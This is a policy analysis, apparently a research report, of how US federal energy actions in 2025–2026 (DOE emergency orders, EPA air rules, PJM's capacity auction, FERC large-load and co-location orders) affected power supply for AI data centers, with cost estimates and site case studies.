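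The department has claimed a much larger effect, saying that more than 17 GW of coal capacity was "saved" in 2025, in an announcement reproduced in T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order*. That is about four times the capacity of all the coal plants under these orders. The rest must be plants whose owners postponed closing them without an order, and rising demand and prices gave those owners reasons to do so anyway.

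Most of the plants in the table ran less than before. Excluding Eddystone and Stanton, they generated a total of 1.5 million MWh in the first quarter of 2026, down 65% from a year earlier. That is an average of about 700 MW, or a fifth of their capacity. Some could not have run much more. Both Schahfer units were offline for repairs in May, and one had not run since the previous summer.

An old plant with low output can still be valuable for a few hours a year. Eddystone generated over 26,000 MWh during heat waves in the summer of 2025, the equivalent of about 34 hours at full output. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defends the Campbell orders similarly, pointing out that the plant ran at more than 650 MW every day during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. He says it probably saved lives.

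Opponents reply that the grid would have coped without the Campbell plant. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, lowered its risk rating for MISO from "elevated" to "normal" for summer 2026. NERC did this without counting Campbell or the other plants under emergency orders.

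### Did the plants help any data center connect?

There is no good evidence that the orders to keep old plants open helped any data center get power. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defends the orders as a way to avoid blackouts and keep prices down, and in doing so he doesn't identify a data center that got power because of them.

NERC's decision not to count the plants helps explain why they did not give planners capacity they could assign to a new customer. A data center needs a promise of power for many years, and a utility cannot base that promise on a plant whose order expires in 90 days. The plants may still have made the grid safer on a particular day.

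Location is another problem, because Eddystone is the only one of the seven plants in PJM, where capacity is short. Even if PJM had counted all 760 MW, the plant would have covered only 11% of the shortfall in PJM's July 2026 auction.

Keeping a plant open can delay new supply, because the plant still uses capacity on nearby transmission lines. The Natural Resources Defense Council argues in its *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing* that this is happening at Eddystone, whose owner has transferred the units' rights to send power into the grid. The environmental group opposes fossil fuel plants in general, but the mechanism is plausible, since new plants often have to wait for transmission capacity.

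The short-term emergency orders are more closely connected to data centers. Between May and October 2026, the Energy Department authorized PJM to call on large customers' backup generators during six periods, each lasting from one day to about a week. The May order specifically mentions data centers, according to DOE's list (2026). The generators are mostly a last resort, for use just before or during the most serious type of grid emergency.

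A data center that runs on its own generators stops drawing power from the grid, so these orders create some of the flexibility that could allow faster connections. But they apply to sites that are already running, and they end after a few days. They would speed up new connections only if utilities could rely on backup generators when planning the grid. The list does not include the number of megawatts PJM called on.

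The Energy Department's forecast also suggests that keeping old plants open is not enough. In July 2025, the department estimated that outages could become 100 times as common by 2030 if 104 GW of plants closed and only 22 GW of new, reliable capacity replaced them. Power Magazine's *Federal Grid Interventions Enter a Second Phase as DOE Extends Emergency Orders* (2025) reports that even with no closures, the department's model showed a 34-fold increase in outages. Most of the solution would therefore have to come from new plants or lower peak demand.

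Other federal policies made some of those new plants harder to build. Trump paused new federal approvals for wind farms in January 2025, and a law passed that July cut tax credits for wind and solar. The think tank Energy Innovation expected the cuts to discourage solar, wind and battery projects and raise wholesale electricity prices 25% by 2030, according to Today Headline's *States, enviro groups fight Trump plan*.

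### What the orders cost, and the court ruling

Campbell is by far the most expensive case. Consumers Energy expects to seek $303 million for its costs through September 2026, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure* (2026). An earlier figure of $259 million, through June, already deducted $239 million that the plant had earned in MISO's market, as The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026) explains. If the newer figure is also a net cost, keeping the plant available cost:

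$303 million ÷ (1,420 MW × 487 days) ≈ $440 per MW-day

Power plants in PJM will receive $325 per MW-day for dependable capacity in the year from June 2028, a price officials had to cap because supply was so short. Campbell's capacity costs more than that even before any adjustment for breakdowns, although a few of the costs may be for repairs that the owner won't need to repeat.

The Sierra Club, which is suing to overturn the orders, estimates the cost for all the plants at more than $600 million, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*. Some owners also object. CenterPoint Energy told the department in February 2026 that Culley needed up to $20.5 million of repairs and 14 weeks offline. The repairs would cost about $200 per kW, far less than a new gas plant, but CenterPoint expected to find more problems and asked to close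 the unit.

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned the first Campbell order. The judges did not dispute that an emergency could begin before an outage. A deteriorating nuclear plant that threatened a serious outage in three years might qualify. But they ruled that a danger qualifies only if it requires immediate action by the Energy Department itself, because the state has not acted and will not act in time.

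The Campbell order failed this test because the NERC report that the department cited found that MISO had enough resources for normal peak demand, and Michigan, MISO and FERC all had their own ways to handle a shortfall. The court also warned that such orders can discourage companies from building new plants, because keeping old plants open holds down the price paid for capacity. If that is right, the orders could eventually leave less power for data centers.

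The ruling had little immediate effect, because the first order had expired more than a year earlier. The department asked the full court to reconsider, and on November 13 it issued a seventh Campbell order, which lasts until February 12, 2027. On December 4, the court refused to reconsider (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The department can still appeal to the Supreme Court.

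Challenges to orders for other plants are also before the D.C. Circuit. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists disputed orders for plants in Washington, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado. The challengers include two of the Craig plant's owners, who had planned its closure for a decade. Santoni's *Green Groups Ask DC Circuit To Halt Pa. Oil Plant Extension* (2026) reports that four environmental groups have challenged the Eddystone orders. The September ruling helps all of these challengers, although the facts differ from plant to plant.

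### Turbine standards and construction permits

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could affect data centers more directly because it sets many of the air pollution rules for on-site power plants and backup generators. It made several changes under the Clean Air Act in 2026, but some were not in force by the end of the year.

| Subject | Status | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine emission standards | In force January 15, 2026 | Fewer turbines need the strictest controls; lighter rules for temporary ones |
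| Construction before a permit | Proposed May 13, 2026; not final in October | Would allow foundations and building shells first |
| Acid Rain Program | Guidance issued July 27, 2026 | Does not apply to plants with no public grid connection |
| Operating permits | In force October 26, 2026 | Limits reopening of earlier construction permit decisions |
| Carbon standards | Partly repealed November 16, 2026 | Removes a carbon capture requirement for some new gas plants |

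The EPA's standards for new turbines limit emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide. The strictest controls use selective catalytic reduction, a chemical treatment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, the final rule requires this treatment only for large new turbines that average more than 45% of their maximum output over a year. The Biden administration had recommended it much more widely. The EPA expects the final rule to cut pollution much less than the earlier proposal would have.

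The most useful part for data centers is a new category for temporary turbines, which can stay at one location for up to 24 months. It covers turbines that use less than 850 million British thermal units of fuel per hour, or about 250 MW of heat. At 35–40% efficiency, such turbines can generate up to about 90–100 MW. That limit is high enough to cover the aeroderivative and industrial turbines that developers use for bridge power, including the 16 MW and 35 MW models at xAI's sites.

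Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the EPA's new turbine rules help. Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) says that they greatly reduce permit obligations for some turbines. National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality* (2026) also describes some permitting relief, but warns that lawsuits over turbines could still affect projects. The October 2026 ruling against xAI confirms that risk.

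The rule probably added little power in 2026. On-site turbines have long waits, so before the EPA completed the rule, developers must have already ordered most of the ones that were running by October. The rule could still have saved some developers weeks of paperwork or the cost of extra pollution controls, but there is no public count of how many used the temporary category.

In May 2026, the EPA proposed letting developers lay foundations, connect utilities and put up building shells, at their own risk, while they wait for an air permit for a power plant or backup generators. Under the agency's traditional interpretation, developers could not begin much of the permanent construction until they had the permit. National Law Review's *Environmental Protection Agency Proposes Flexibility for Pre-Permit Construction Under Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the proposal would write recent EPA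 guidance into the regulations, so some developers may already have started early.

The new rule can save at most the time that permitting and construction can overlap. If a permit takes 12 months and the developer can do eight months of work without it, the rule saves at most eight months. It saves nothing if the site then has to wait longer for a transformer or a grid connection. Many states run their own permit programs and would have to adopt the change before developers there could use it.

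The Acid Rain Program guidance applies only to plants without a public grid connection, which Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*, calls "islanded" plants. It removes one set of federal requirements, but these plants still need other air permits. Jones also reports that critics' main concern about the EPA's changes as a group is that faster procedures can leave nearby residents with less information and fewer chances to object.

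The partial repeal of the carbon standards matters mainly for plants that will run well into the 2030s. From 2032, the standards would have required new gas plants that run most of the time to capture 90% of their emissions, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). Removing this requirement may make such plants easier to finance. The repeal could not have increased the power available in 2026, because it took effect only that November.

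### The emergency auction in PJM

In January 2026, the White House tried to get new power plants built in PJM, whose capacity auction had just fallen short for the first time. Energy Secretary Wright, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and the governors of all 13 PJM states signed the White House National Energy Dominance Council's *Statement of Principles Regarding PJM* (2026). They asked PJM to hold a special auction by September. The statement had no legal force. PJM would have to design the auction, and FERC would have to approve it.

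PJM's normal auctions commit plants for only one year, which gives investors little certainty about a plant that may run for decades. The special auction would guarantee payments for 15 years. Data centers would pay for the new capacity unless they had arranged their own or agreed to let the grid operator cut their power. The governors promised to use their influence over state regulators to make electricity rates follow the same principle. DOE's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) predicted more than $15 billion of new plants.

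PJM's initial response was cautious and did not directly address the demands, according to Behr's *White House, states plunge into power market politics* (2026). PJM then spent months negotiating with utilities, power plant owners and large customers. On June 30, these groups voted on 13 designs for the auction, and only one passed the two-thirds threshold that PJM used to measure support. Mondaq's *PJM Takes A Step Forward In Dealing With Capacity Shortfall* (2026) reports that this design came from a group of utilities and the Data Center Coalition, an industry association. The design would have let utilities and large customers tell PJM how much capacity to buy for them.

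PJM filed its own plan with FERC on July 31, two weeks after a second auction had fallen short by 6,831 MW. The plan was to buy up to that amount, at an average price of no more than $555 per MW-day:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.4 billion a year

The total could reach about $21 billion over 15 years. Somebody has to pay it even if the expected data centers never open, so the dispute was mostly about who would bear that risk.

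On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) explains that FERC approved the price cap and the 15-year contracts. It was not satisfied with how PJM divided the costs among local areas, or with the $1.5 million per megawatt in security that PJM wanted from electricity suppliers. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) reports that FERC's chair called the situation a "mess".

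PJM submitted a revised plan on October 29. According to PJM (2026), bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM would publish the results on May 10. PJM would also recalculate how much to buy, and buy less if data centers signed their own contracts with new plants in the meantime.

After utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need only 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*), less than a tenth of the July shortfall. If the estimate is right, much of the shortage that prompted the auction came from projects that utilities no longer expect to need power by 2028.

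This makes the delay look less harmful than it did in September. If PJM had bought the full 6,831 MW on schedule, customers might have had to spend 15 years paying for plants they didn't need. But utilities' forecasts could rise again, and plants take so long to build that waiting for certainty is also risky.

In March 2026, the White House said it expected its intervention to produce "the single largest development of power plants in U.S. history." By December, PJM had bought nothing through the special auction. The winning plants would have until the year beginning in June 2032 to start operating, so even an auction held on time in September 2026 would not have supplied data centers with more power that year.

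### The companies' promise to pay for their own power

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades that serve them. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates and to pay for the infrastructure whether or not they use it.

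Supporters presented the pledge as a way to keep local opposition to data centers from growing. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Senator Jon Husted says it solves the problem people were worried about, meaning their electricity bills. If he is right, the pledge could help developers get local approval for sites that residents would otherwise oppose.

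The pledge is voluntary, and Bisnow's *Tech Giants Gather At White House* reports that it has no binding commitments or means of enforcement. Rob Gramlich, a former economic adviser to FERC, said that neither the White House nor the companies could set electricity rates on their own. The pledge therefore becomes enforceable only where a state or utility writes it into a tariff or contract.

It is also hard to attribute any power plant to the pledge. The companies did not promise a number of megawatts or a date. xAI, Meta and Oracle had planned on-site plants before they signed, mainly to avoid waiting for the grid. A company that wants to keep its promise by building a large gas plant faces the same equipment shortage as other buyers, because the factories are sold out. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, warned that the pledge "creates a significant bottleneck" for large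 technology companies.

The promise to pay for unused infrastructure could have a more useful effect on connection queues. A developer that had to pay for upgrades at every site where it requested power would probably withdraw duplicate requests much earlier. For this to work, states would have to apply the same terms to every large customer, including the many speculative developers that did not sign.

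## What did FERC change about connecting data centers?

Between December 2025 and June 2026, FERC ordered PJM to create new services for data centers beside power plants, and told all six grid operators it regulates to defend or change their rules for large loads. Most of the resulting rules were still proposals in December 2026. PJM's new services will start in March 2027 at the earliest.

### Where federal authority ends

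Connecting a data center to the grid involves both state and federal authority. States regulate the retail rates the data center pays its local utility and decide where companies can build power plants. But the connection may also require upgrades to interstate transmission lines, which FERC regulates.

Local utilities have usually run the connection process. In comments to FERC in November 2025, PJM (2025) wrote that ending their control of the process would be a significant development, and that it expected many others to debate whether FERC had the authority to do so.

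In June 2026, FERC claimed sole authority to regulate how PJM and its utilities study the transmission service for a large load, such as a data center, including whether it requires new lines (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). FERC relies partly on a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that upheld its authority over transmission service sold separately to retail customers. A utility may therefore have to follow federal rules when it studies a data center's effect on the grid, and state rules when it sets the data center's electricity rate.

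Most of Texas is outside these rules because ERCOT's grid lies entirely within the state and has only limited links to its neighbors. Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* lists transmission within a single state as outside FERC's authority. The June orders also don't cover the large utilities in the Southeast and West that run their own transmission systems. Of the five largest AI sites, only New Carlisle and Prometheus are in a region whose grid operator received an order.

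### From the Energy Department's request to FERC's orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. He wanted standard procedures and contracts, including for data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. He also proposed studying such a data center and its plant together, because placing them side by side can reduce the grid upgrades that either would need alone.

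FERC had already opened a case about a narrower problem in February 2025. Long waits in PJM had led developers to prefer co-location, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. But PJM's tariff, the FERC-approved document that contains its rates and rules, did not make clear what grid service a co-located data center needed or what it should pay.

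On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's co-location rules unjust and unreasonable, the legal finding required to replace them. It ordered PJM to create new services for data centers that can limit how much power they take from the grid. FERC declined to decide who has jurisdiction over connecting retail customers through co-location.

FERC issued two further orders on April 16, 2026. One accepted some of PJM's new rules for power plants that serve co-located data centers. In the other, the commissioners promised to act on Wright's request by the end of June. They had received more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*.

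On June 18, FERC chose separate orders for the six grid operators over a national rule. Each operator had 60 days to show why its tariff was adequate or explain how to fix it. FERC asked them to address five subjects:

- How utilities and grid operators study requests from large loads.
- How to keep the cost of upgrades from falling on other customers.
- How to treat co-location and behind-the-meter generation.
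- What services to offer data centers that can reduce their demand.
- How to study power plants together with the large loads they serve.

The PJM order describes a timely study as one that takes 60–90 days, while Dominion's study in Virginia, described earlier, took more than eight months. The order also suggests a threshold of 50 MW for large loads instead of Wright's 20 MW, though each grid operator could propose its own.

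The replies were due on August 17, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*. FERC would allow up to 90 more days for operators that could describe the changes they were preparing. Most of them filed their proposals in mid-November, when that extra time would have run out.

### What a 500 MW data center could draw and what it would pay

Also on June 18, FERC largely upheld its December order on co-location in PJM and settled many details of the three new services. A 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW power plant, for example, would need 100 MW from the grid while the plant is running and all 500 MW if the plant stops.

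Under PJM's existing network service, the grid operator plans to supply the full 500 MW at all hours, so the data center may have to wait for upgrades that it would rarely use. The new services let it start sooner or avoid some of those upgrades:

- **Interim non-firm service** is for a data center that wants the full network service but must wait for upgrades. Until they are finished, it can draw as much as PJM finds the grid can reliably supply, and PJM can cut that supply when the grid is short.
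- **Firm contract demand** gives the data center a guaranteed amount, in this case 100 MW, and forbids it to draw more.
- **Non-firm contract demand** also sets a maximum, but PJM can reduce the supply when the grid is short.

The difference in capacity charges follows from figures given earlier. PJM's December 2025 auction implied about 0.93 MW of dependable capacity for each megawatt of guaranteed demand, and capacity in the July 2026 auction cost $325 per MW-day. For the full 500 MW, the yearly charge would be:

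500 MW × 0.93 × $325 × 365 ≈ $55 million

| Service | Maximum draw from the grid | Transmission charge | Capacity charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing network service | 500 MW, guaranteed | Network rate on full demand | $55 million |
| Interim non-firm | Whatever PJM can spare | Network rate | None |
| Firm contract demand | 100 MW, guaranteed | Rate for 100 MW | $11 million |
| Non-firm contract demand | 100 MW, when available | Rate for 100 MW | Presumably none |

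The terms for the interim service come from Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025). PJM's *Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders* (2026) adds that customers of all three new services must pay some administrative charges and part of the cost of running more expensive plants when lines are full. Even when they draw no power, co-located data centers must also pay for regulation, which keeps the grid's frequency steady, and for black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout.

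Firm contract demand would save the data center about $44 million a year in capacity charges, but the computing equipment at a 500 MW site loses that much value in about eight days of waiting. PJM's proposed rules also require an existing plant to give up some of its rights to deliver capacity to the grid when it starts serving a data center, POWER reports. A company that owned both the plant and the data center would lose part of the saving. The main attraction is that a 100 MW connection may be ready earlier than a 500 MW one, because it may need fewer upgrades.

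The drawback is that the data center loses the plant's 400 MW whenever the plant stops. If that power came from a single generator that worked 95% of the time, the data center would have to cut its demand to 100 MW or run on backup power for about 440 hours a year. A developer could reduce this risk by combining 100 MW of firm service with 400 MW of non-firm service. The data center could draw the full 500 MW during an outage at the plant if the grid had enough to spare. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) confirms that customers can combine the two contract demand services. They cannot combine either one with the interim service.

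FERC also made it harder to avoid transmission charges with on-site generation. Under PJM's older rules, a customer could subtract an unlimited amount of behind-the-meter generation from the demand on which it paid those charges. A 500 MW data center with a 400 MW plant could pay for only 100 MW, while still relying on the grid if the plant failed. FERC accepted a 50 MW limit on the amount a customer can subtract, so the same data center would pay for 450 MW (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026).

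Customers who had contracts for on-site generation by December 18, 2025 can keep the older treatment until those contracts end. Others can still pay for 100 MW if they choose contract demand and accept a limit on what they draw from the grid. This gives developers a reason to install controls that protect the grid, instead of rewarding them just for owning a generator.

Some costs could still fall on other customers. A data center with a small contract uses a transmission system that others have largely paid for, and it may pay less toward that system than it would under full network service. Commissioner Chang (2026) supported the June order in a separate statement, but she warned about such cost shifts and said she was ready to consider changes if they happened.

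### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut some data centers first

The new services are voluntary. PJM also wanted a mandatory rule for new loads of 50 MW or more that did not bring their own generation or otherwise secure enough supply. In a shortage, PJM would have cut power to these loads before calling on other customers who are paid to reduce their demand. PJM's board announced the plan in July 2026, after a second consecutive capacity auction fell short.

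According to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*, the affected data centers would have received an hourly payment equal to half the penalty rate that applies to existing demand-reduction customers during a full emergency. PJM acknowledged that it had no authority to cut power to individual sites and would need utilities and states to do it.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). State regulators decide which retail customers lose power first, and PJM's plan would have made much of that decision through a federal tariff.

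The rejection meant that new data centers would not be the first customers to have their power cut. It also deprived PJM of its main tool for connecting them during a capacity shortage without making service less reliable for everyone else. FERC had suspended PJM's special auction for new power plants ten days earlier, so by mid-October two of PJM's responses to the shortage were delayed or blocked.

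### What the grid operators proposed

ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern states, filed its proposal on November 13. PJM, MISO, New York's NYISO and California's CAISO followed on November 16, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. SPP had filed by December 1. The table summarizes their main proposals as described in Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

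| Grid operator | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| PJM | One 12-month study for large loads and power plants; three new services |
| SPP | Limit on shared upgrade costs; interruptible service tied to power prices |
| MISO | Standard agreements for recovering upgrade costs; public cost dashboard |
| NYISO | New study procedures; firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal services |
| CAISO | Local utilities stay in charge; interim flexible connections |
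| ISO New England | Customers who want firm service must bring new supply; exit fee |

PJM's plan is the broadest. PJM calls the combined study the Fast Energization Process and says it should take half as long as the current two-year process. PJM would first screen for projects likely to go ahead, then run one full study of the grid instead of three. It would also keep a registry of large loads and study any increase above their current demand.

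A combined study could help a developer building both a data center and a power plant, because PJM would calculate their effects together. It may not help a data center that only wants grid power, since twelve months is longer than the Virginia study took and far longer than the 60–90 days in FERC's order. The Data Center Coalition told PJM's board in October that combining the studies might lengthen delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. The group represents companies that will pay more of the grid's costs under the plan, but its concern about timing is reasonable.

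To use PJM's three new services, a customer would have to show that it could reduce its demand within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure to reduce demand in time would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. A suspension could cost a data center that depends on the service far more than it had saved in capacity charges, so operators would need reliable controls and probably backup power.

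SPP had less to change because FERC had already approved its faster studies for large loads and a conditional service that can last up to seven years. Its new proposal would limit how much other customers in the region pay for an upgrade to $500,000 per MW of new demand or $25 million, whichever is less. The limit would be $25 million for any site above 50 MW, so a 500 MW data center that needed $100 million of upgrades would have to pay $75 million itself.

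SPP also proposed a service for loads that need no new lines but agree to stop drawing power whenever the local price exceeds $25 per MWh. Holland & Knight notes that this is well below the price triggers in MISO, New York and New England. A cryptocurrency miner might accept these terms, but an AI data center with expensive chips would need another source of power for many hours of the year.

MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, had announced some of its changes earlier. In July, it planned to file a faster process for power plants that serve a co-located load and send nothing to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). It also planned to study new loads and their power plants at the same time instead of one after the other.

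### Which rules were in force by December 2026?

The provisions already in force mostly help power plants connect. Since April 16, a developer in PJM has been able to request a grid connection smaller than a new plant's full output if the rest will go to a co-located data center. PJM studies only the upgrades needed for the smaller connection. National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection* adds that such a plant may skip later studies if it needs no upgrades, start operating at a limited level before upgrades are complete, or use spare capacity in an existing plant's connection.

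| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| PJM's options for plants serving co-located loads | In force since April 16, 2026 |
| PJM's fast track for up to ten large plant projects a year | In force in stages from June 10 and July 31, 2026 |
| SPP's large-load studies and conditional service | Approved by FERC |
| PJM's three new services | Proposed start on March 16, 2027 |
| PJM's combined 12-month study | First applications expected in late November 2027 |
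| Other proposals from November 2026 | Waiting for FERC's decision |

The fast track comes from a separate FERC order of June 9 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track*, 2026). It is for large power plants that can add significant capacity quickly. Even with faster approval, their developers need turbines and construction crews.

PJM's three new services did not yet exist in early December, so no data center could have received power under them by then. No data center is known to have started up because of the April provisions either. A developer who first used those provisions in April would have had less than eight months to complete any remaining studies, build the plant and connect it.

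The combined study will take even longer to have an effect. If PJM accepts the first applications in late November 2027 and finishes on time, the results will arrive around the end of 2028. Utilities would still have to order equipment and build the upgrades.

### Did FERC do enough?

FERC acted on Wright's request in less than eight months, which is fast for a change affecting six regional markets. It used separate cases to gather evidence on each region, which helps legally because FERC generally has to find an existing tariff unjust or unreasonable before it can impose a replacement. The orders also left retail rates and siting to the states, which gives opponents less to challenge in court.

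FERC's chair, Laura Swett, also emphasized the need to protect existing deals. In its June order, FERC told PJM to give developers time to finish agreements that are nearly complete. A sudden change to a single national process might have forced some developers to start again. Commissioner David LaCerte has said that FERC will dictate solutions if the grid operators don't solve the problems themselves (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

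However, the June orders did much less than Wright had asked for. They "do not change any tariff" (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*), and they set no national procedure. Sorg and Paullin (2026) also report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC did less than the administration wanted, but put the grid operators on a "short leash". Developers now face six sets of proposed rules, plus different rules in Texas and at utilities that belong to no grid operator.

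The higher size threshold matters little for AI, since the largest sites are far above both 20 MW and 50 MW. The limited geographic coverage matters more, because a national rule could have reached utilities in the Southeast and West, though not most of Texas. But a national rule probably would not have connected data centers much sooner. Utilities would still have needed time to rewrite their tariffs, and states would probably have challenged any rule that took over retail connections.

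The delay in PJM is harder to defend. FERC opened the co-location case in February 2025 and ordered the new services that December, but customers cannot use them until at least March 2027. Part of the delay came from PJM, which asked in July 2026 for more time to comply with some of the June order because, it said, the co-location and large-load cases raised many of the same issues (PJM, 2026). An association of PJM's industrial customers supported the request, but a developer waiting for interim power would have had reason to want PJM to finish the co-location rules first.

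## Did federal action change how much frontier compute was running by the end of 2026?

Federal action probably changed how much frontier compute was running by the end of 2026 only slightly. Actions taken in 2025 and 2026 may have brought forward between zero and 2 GW of IT power, or up to about 8% of the AI capacity running in the United States, but little evidence supports a figure near the top of that range. The largest sites got their power mainly through utility plans, equipment orders and state decisions, many of which came before the federal actions.

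### Why nobody can observe the effect directly

The effect of federal action is the capacity running in December 2026 minus the capacity that would have been running if federal energy policy had stayed as it was in early January 2025. Satellite images and company filings give a rough estimate of the first. The second can't be observed, and no part of the country was unaffected by federal policy and could serve as a comparison. Texas comes closest because most FERC rules don't apply there, but it also differs from other states in having its own power market, a new state law on large loads and an audit that froze approvals in August 2026.

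The starting point also included policies that helped or hindered power supply, such as tax credits for wind and solar, carbon standards for new gas plants and, from January 14, President Biden's order on federal sites. A different administration would also have changed some of these, especially after PJM's capacity auction fell short, so holding policy fixed is a convenient standard for comparison but not a realistic one.

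If chip supply limited total computing in 2026, a site that got power early may have used chips that would otherwise have gone to another site. The estimates below therefore measure the powered capacity that federal action could have brought forward, and the gain in computing would be smaller.

### Which actions came early enough?

About 23 months passed between President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the end of 2026, less than the lead time of most power equipment. At the average wait of 128 weeks, a utility had to order a large transformer by July 2024 to receive it by the end of 2026. A grid connection that takes 46 months had to start by about February 2023. Even an aeroderivative turbine with the shortest lead time had to be ordered by about June 2025.

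Federal action had slightly more opportunity to affect whole sites, but it could have influenced the start of only the faster projects. Epoch AI found that large sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, so one that reached 1 GW in December 2026 would have started between spring 2023 and December 2025.

The table applies the same reasoning to each federal action.

| Action | Date | What still had to happen | Power by the end of 2026? |
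|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders for old plants | From May 2025 | Nothing, if the plant worked | Possible |
| Data center permitting order | July 2025 | Up to two years of construction | Unlikely |
| Speed to Power program | September 2025 | About three years for a new line | No |
| Loan guarantee for AEP | October 2025 | Rebuilding of each line | Possible on a few lines |
| EPA turbine standards | January 2026 | Installation of turbines already on order | Possible |
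| Ratepayer pledge | March 2026 | New plants and state rate decisions | No |
| FERC's options for plants beside data centers | April 2026 | Studies and construction | Very unlikely |
| EPA's Acid Rain guidance | July 2026 | Completion of an off-grid plant | Possible, but small |
| PJM's new services | March 2027 at the earliest | FERC's approval of the final terms | No |
| PJM's special auction | Bidding due in March 2027 | Construction, with a deadline in 2032–2033 | No |

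Passing this test shows only that an action could have had an effect. The emergency orders pass easily because the plants already existed. The orders on backup generators also pass easily, but they applied only to sites that were already running.

### How New Carlisle got its power

Amazon's site in Indiana gets its electricity from Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of AEP. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and estimates that seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power were running by June 23, 2025. The first emergency order for a plant in PJM had come less than a month earlier, and FERC did not order PJM to create new services for data centers until December 2025.

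The utility, AEP, had started planning much earlier. In June 2024, it presented $156 million of transmission upgrades to connect a single 1,100 MW customer by 2026, according to *Direct Testimony of Benjamin Inskeep* (Inskeep, 2024). The testimony doesn't name the customer, but the size and date fit New Carlisle. If the customer was Amazon, the upgrades cost less than 0.5% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the site.

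I&M expected 4,400 MW of new data center demand by 2030, more than its existing Indiana peak of about 2,800 MW. Yet it told regulators that these customers would need only direct connections and local upgrades, not the regional lines that take longest to build. This probably explains how such a large site could connect in much less than the four-year average. Inskeep, testifying for a consumer group worried about costs, cited this to warn that there might be no capacity left for later customers.

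Amazon and I&M also settled the main commercial terms before the change of administration. On November 22, 2024, Indiana Michigan Power (2024) announced an agreement with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and consumer representatives on rates for large customers. State regulators approved it with changes in February 2025, according to Utility Dive. By September 2025, I&M had signed service agreements for about 3,400 MW of large loads, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026). The order does not give New Carlisle's share.

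New power plants contributed little to this early supply. A planning document from Indiana Michigan Power (2025) lists only 280 MW of new solar contracts and 100 MW of wind starting in 2025 or 2026. At the rates PJM uses to count dependable capacity, they were worth about 70 MW:

280 MW × 0.13 + 100 MW × 0.34 ≈ 70 MW

The site must therefore have relied mostly on capacity that I&M already had or could buy. I&M uses a PJM option that lets a utility show it has enough capacity of its own instead of buying it in the auction. This makes it even less likely that the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, the only one in PJM under a long-running emergency order, made the site's connection possible.

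### How Microsoft's Fairwater sites got theirs

The first two sites in Fairwater, Microsoft's network of large AI sites, are in Georgia and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart. Microsoft said it had spread the network over several regions to get enough power, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. This way around local shortages did not need a change in federal rules.

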